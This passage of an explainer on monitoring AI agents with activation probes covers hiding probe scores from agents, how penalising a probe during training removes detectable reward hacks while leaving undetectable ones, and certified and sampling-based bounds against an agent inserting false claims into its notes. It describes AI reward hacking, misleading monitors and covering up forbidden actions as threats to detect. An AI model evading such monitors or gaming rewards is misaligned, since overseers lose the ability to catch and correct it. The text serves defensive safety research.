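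Keeping scores out of the context is easy as long as people only read them. In Baldelli and colleagues' experiments, writers needed a score after each sentence to learn which sentences changed it, and an agent that gets no scores has nothing comparable to learn from. Keeping the scores hidden is harder when engineers want the probe to prevent harm as well as record it, because every blocked action gives the agent some feedback. Engineers can reduce this feedback by reviewing flagged actions later, but then some harmful actions go ahead. A reasonable compromise is to block only actions that would be hard to undo, such as deleting the user's files, and to log everything else silently. Hiding the scores doesn't prevent drift, which can happen without any feedback from the probe.

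Keeping scores out of training is more controversial. Suppose that 10% of an agent's runs contain a reward hack and the probe detects nine out of ten of them. Developers add a penalty for high scores, and training eliminates 95% of the hacks that the probe can detect but none of the others. Hacks fall from 10% of runs to 1.45%, which is a large improvement, but the probe now detects only 31% of those that remain. Alarms fall by 95%, while hacks fall by about 86%. This can happen even if the model has no information about the probe, because training leaves the hacks that the probe can't detect.

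Whether this is a good trade depends on what the remaining hacks can do and whether the developers have another way to find them. Developers would probably accept it for a nuisance such as sloppy tests. They should be more reluctant if the probe is their only way to detect a rare but disastrous behaviour.

Researchers have had the same argument about written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories and institutes, warns that the ability to monitor it may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect that ability. On the other side, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) discusses *process supervision*, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good results. Process supervision may make models safer but may also require training on the written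 reasoning. The brief leaves open the possibility that developers should use it even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor.

Caution seems more warranted with activations than with written reasoning. A person can often see that written reasoning has become vague or has stopped matching the model's actions, but nobody can see this in a list of 4,096 numbers. Developers would have to label new examples and retrain the probe to detect it, and labels are already scarce.

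*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* limits the damage by taking the lie detector's reading from the original model's activations, not from those of the model in training. Training can then change the score only by changing the text, which people can inspect. To check that this choice hadn't made the results look better than they were, the researchers also trained a new probe on the trained model's activations, and the rate of undetected lies was similar. HackTrace's activation-based penalty still detected coding shortcuts after training, which also suggests that a penalty doesn't always ruin the monitor.

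Developers can also keep one tool out of training and use it only to evaluate the finished model. If they reject versions that the tool flags, they still select somewhat for models that evade it, but choosing among five versions is much weaker selection than thousands of training steps. The bigger danger is that the reserved tool may share the weaknesses of the one used in training and so miss the same hacks.

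### Worst-case guarantees

Testing can show that a tool works on the states engineers sampled. A *certified bound* is a proven limit on how much the tool's reading can change across a defined set of inputs. If that set included everything the agent could write, the engineers wouldn't need to know what drives the agent's behavior or whether it is trying to mislead them.

Such a proof is easy for a linear probe when the set consists of activations. If an activation's score is above the threshold by $m$, every activation within $m/\|w\|$ of it also scores above the threshold, whatever the size of the model. But the agent changes text, so the engineers would also have to prove a limit on how far a change in the text can move the activation.

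They could do this layer by layer, but the bound gets looser with depth. Suppose each layer can enlarge a difference by at most 20%. Over 4 layers, a difference can roughly double at most, which is still a useful bound. Over 80 layers, the number in Llama 3.3 70B, the limit is a factor of $1.2^{80}$, or about 2.2 million. The true change is almost certainly far smaller, but the proof can't rule out the worst case. These bounds are therefore most informative for networks with few layers.

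Random sampling avoids the problem of depth. Suppose the engineers run their monitor many times, each time on a random selection of the agent's notes that includes each note with probability $q$, and raise an alarm if more than half of the runs flag a hack. If someone changes $r$ of the notes, only the runs that include a changed note can give a different answer. The share of runs that flag a hack therefore changes by at most

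$$1 - (1-q)^r.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and three changed notes, that is 0.271. If 80% of the runs flag a hack when the notes are accurate, at least 52.9% still flag it after the agent puts the same false claim into three notes, so the alarm goes off. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the model.

However, each run sees only a tenth of the notes, so the monitor may be much less accurate, and hundreds of runs for each reading would take a lot of compute. The guarantee also limits only how much the reading can change, so a monitor that was wrong about the accurate notes may stay wrong. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only a few changed notes. With 100 changed notes, the bound is above 0.9999, which is too high to guarantee anything, and a long-running agent may have written every note in the file.

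DAgger's guarantee, by contrast, applies to the situations a system creates for itself, however different from the original data, but it limits only the average error. A ten-hour run needs a bound that covers the agent's own inputs and holds in the worst case, and neither approach provides one.

### What laboratories use now

At least one developer, Google, already uses activation-based probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, drawing on findings by Kramár and colleagues. This fits a wider change at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the company's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific safety problems.

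Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had shifted its priorities towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The work includes detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't state and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as real cyberattacks by AI systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In such investigations, people have time to test a tool's suggestion before they believe it.

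Live monitoring gives them less time. Lindsey also describes it as increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.
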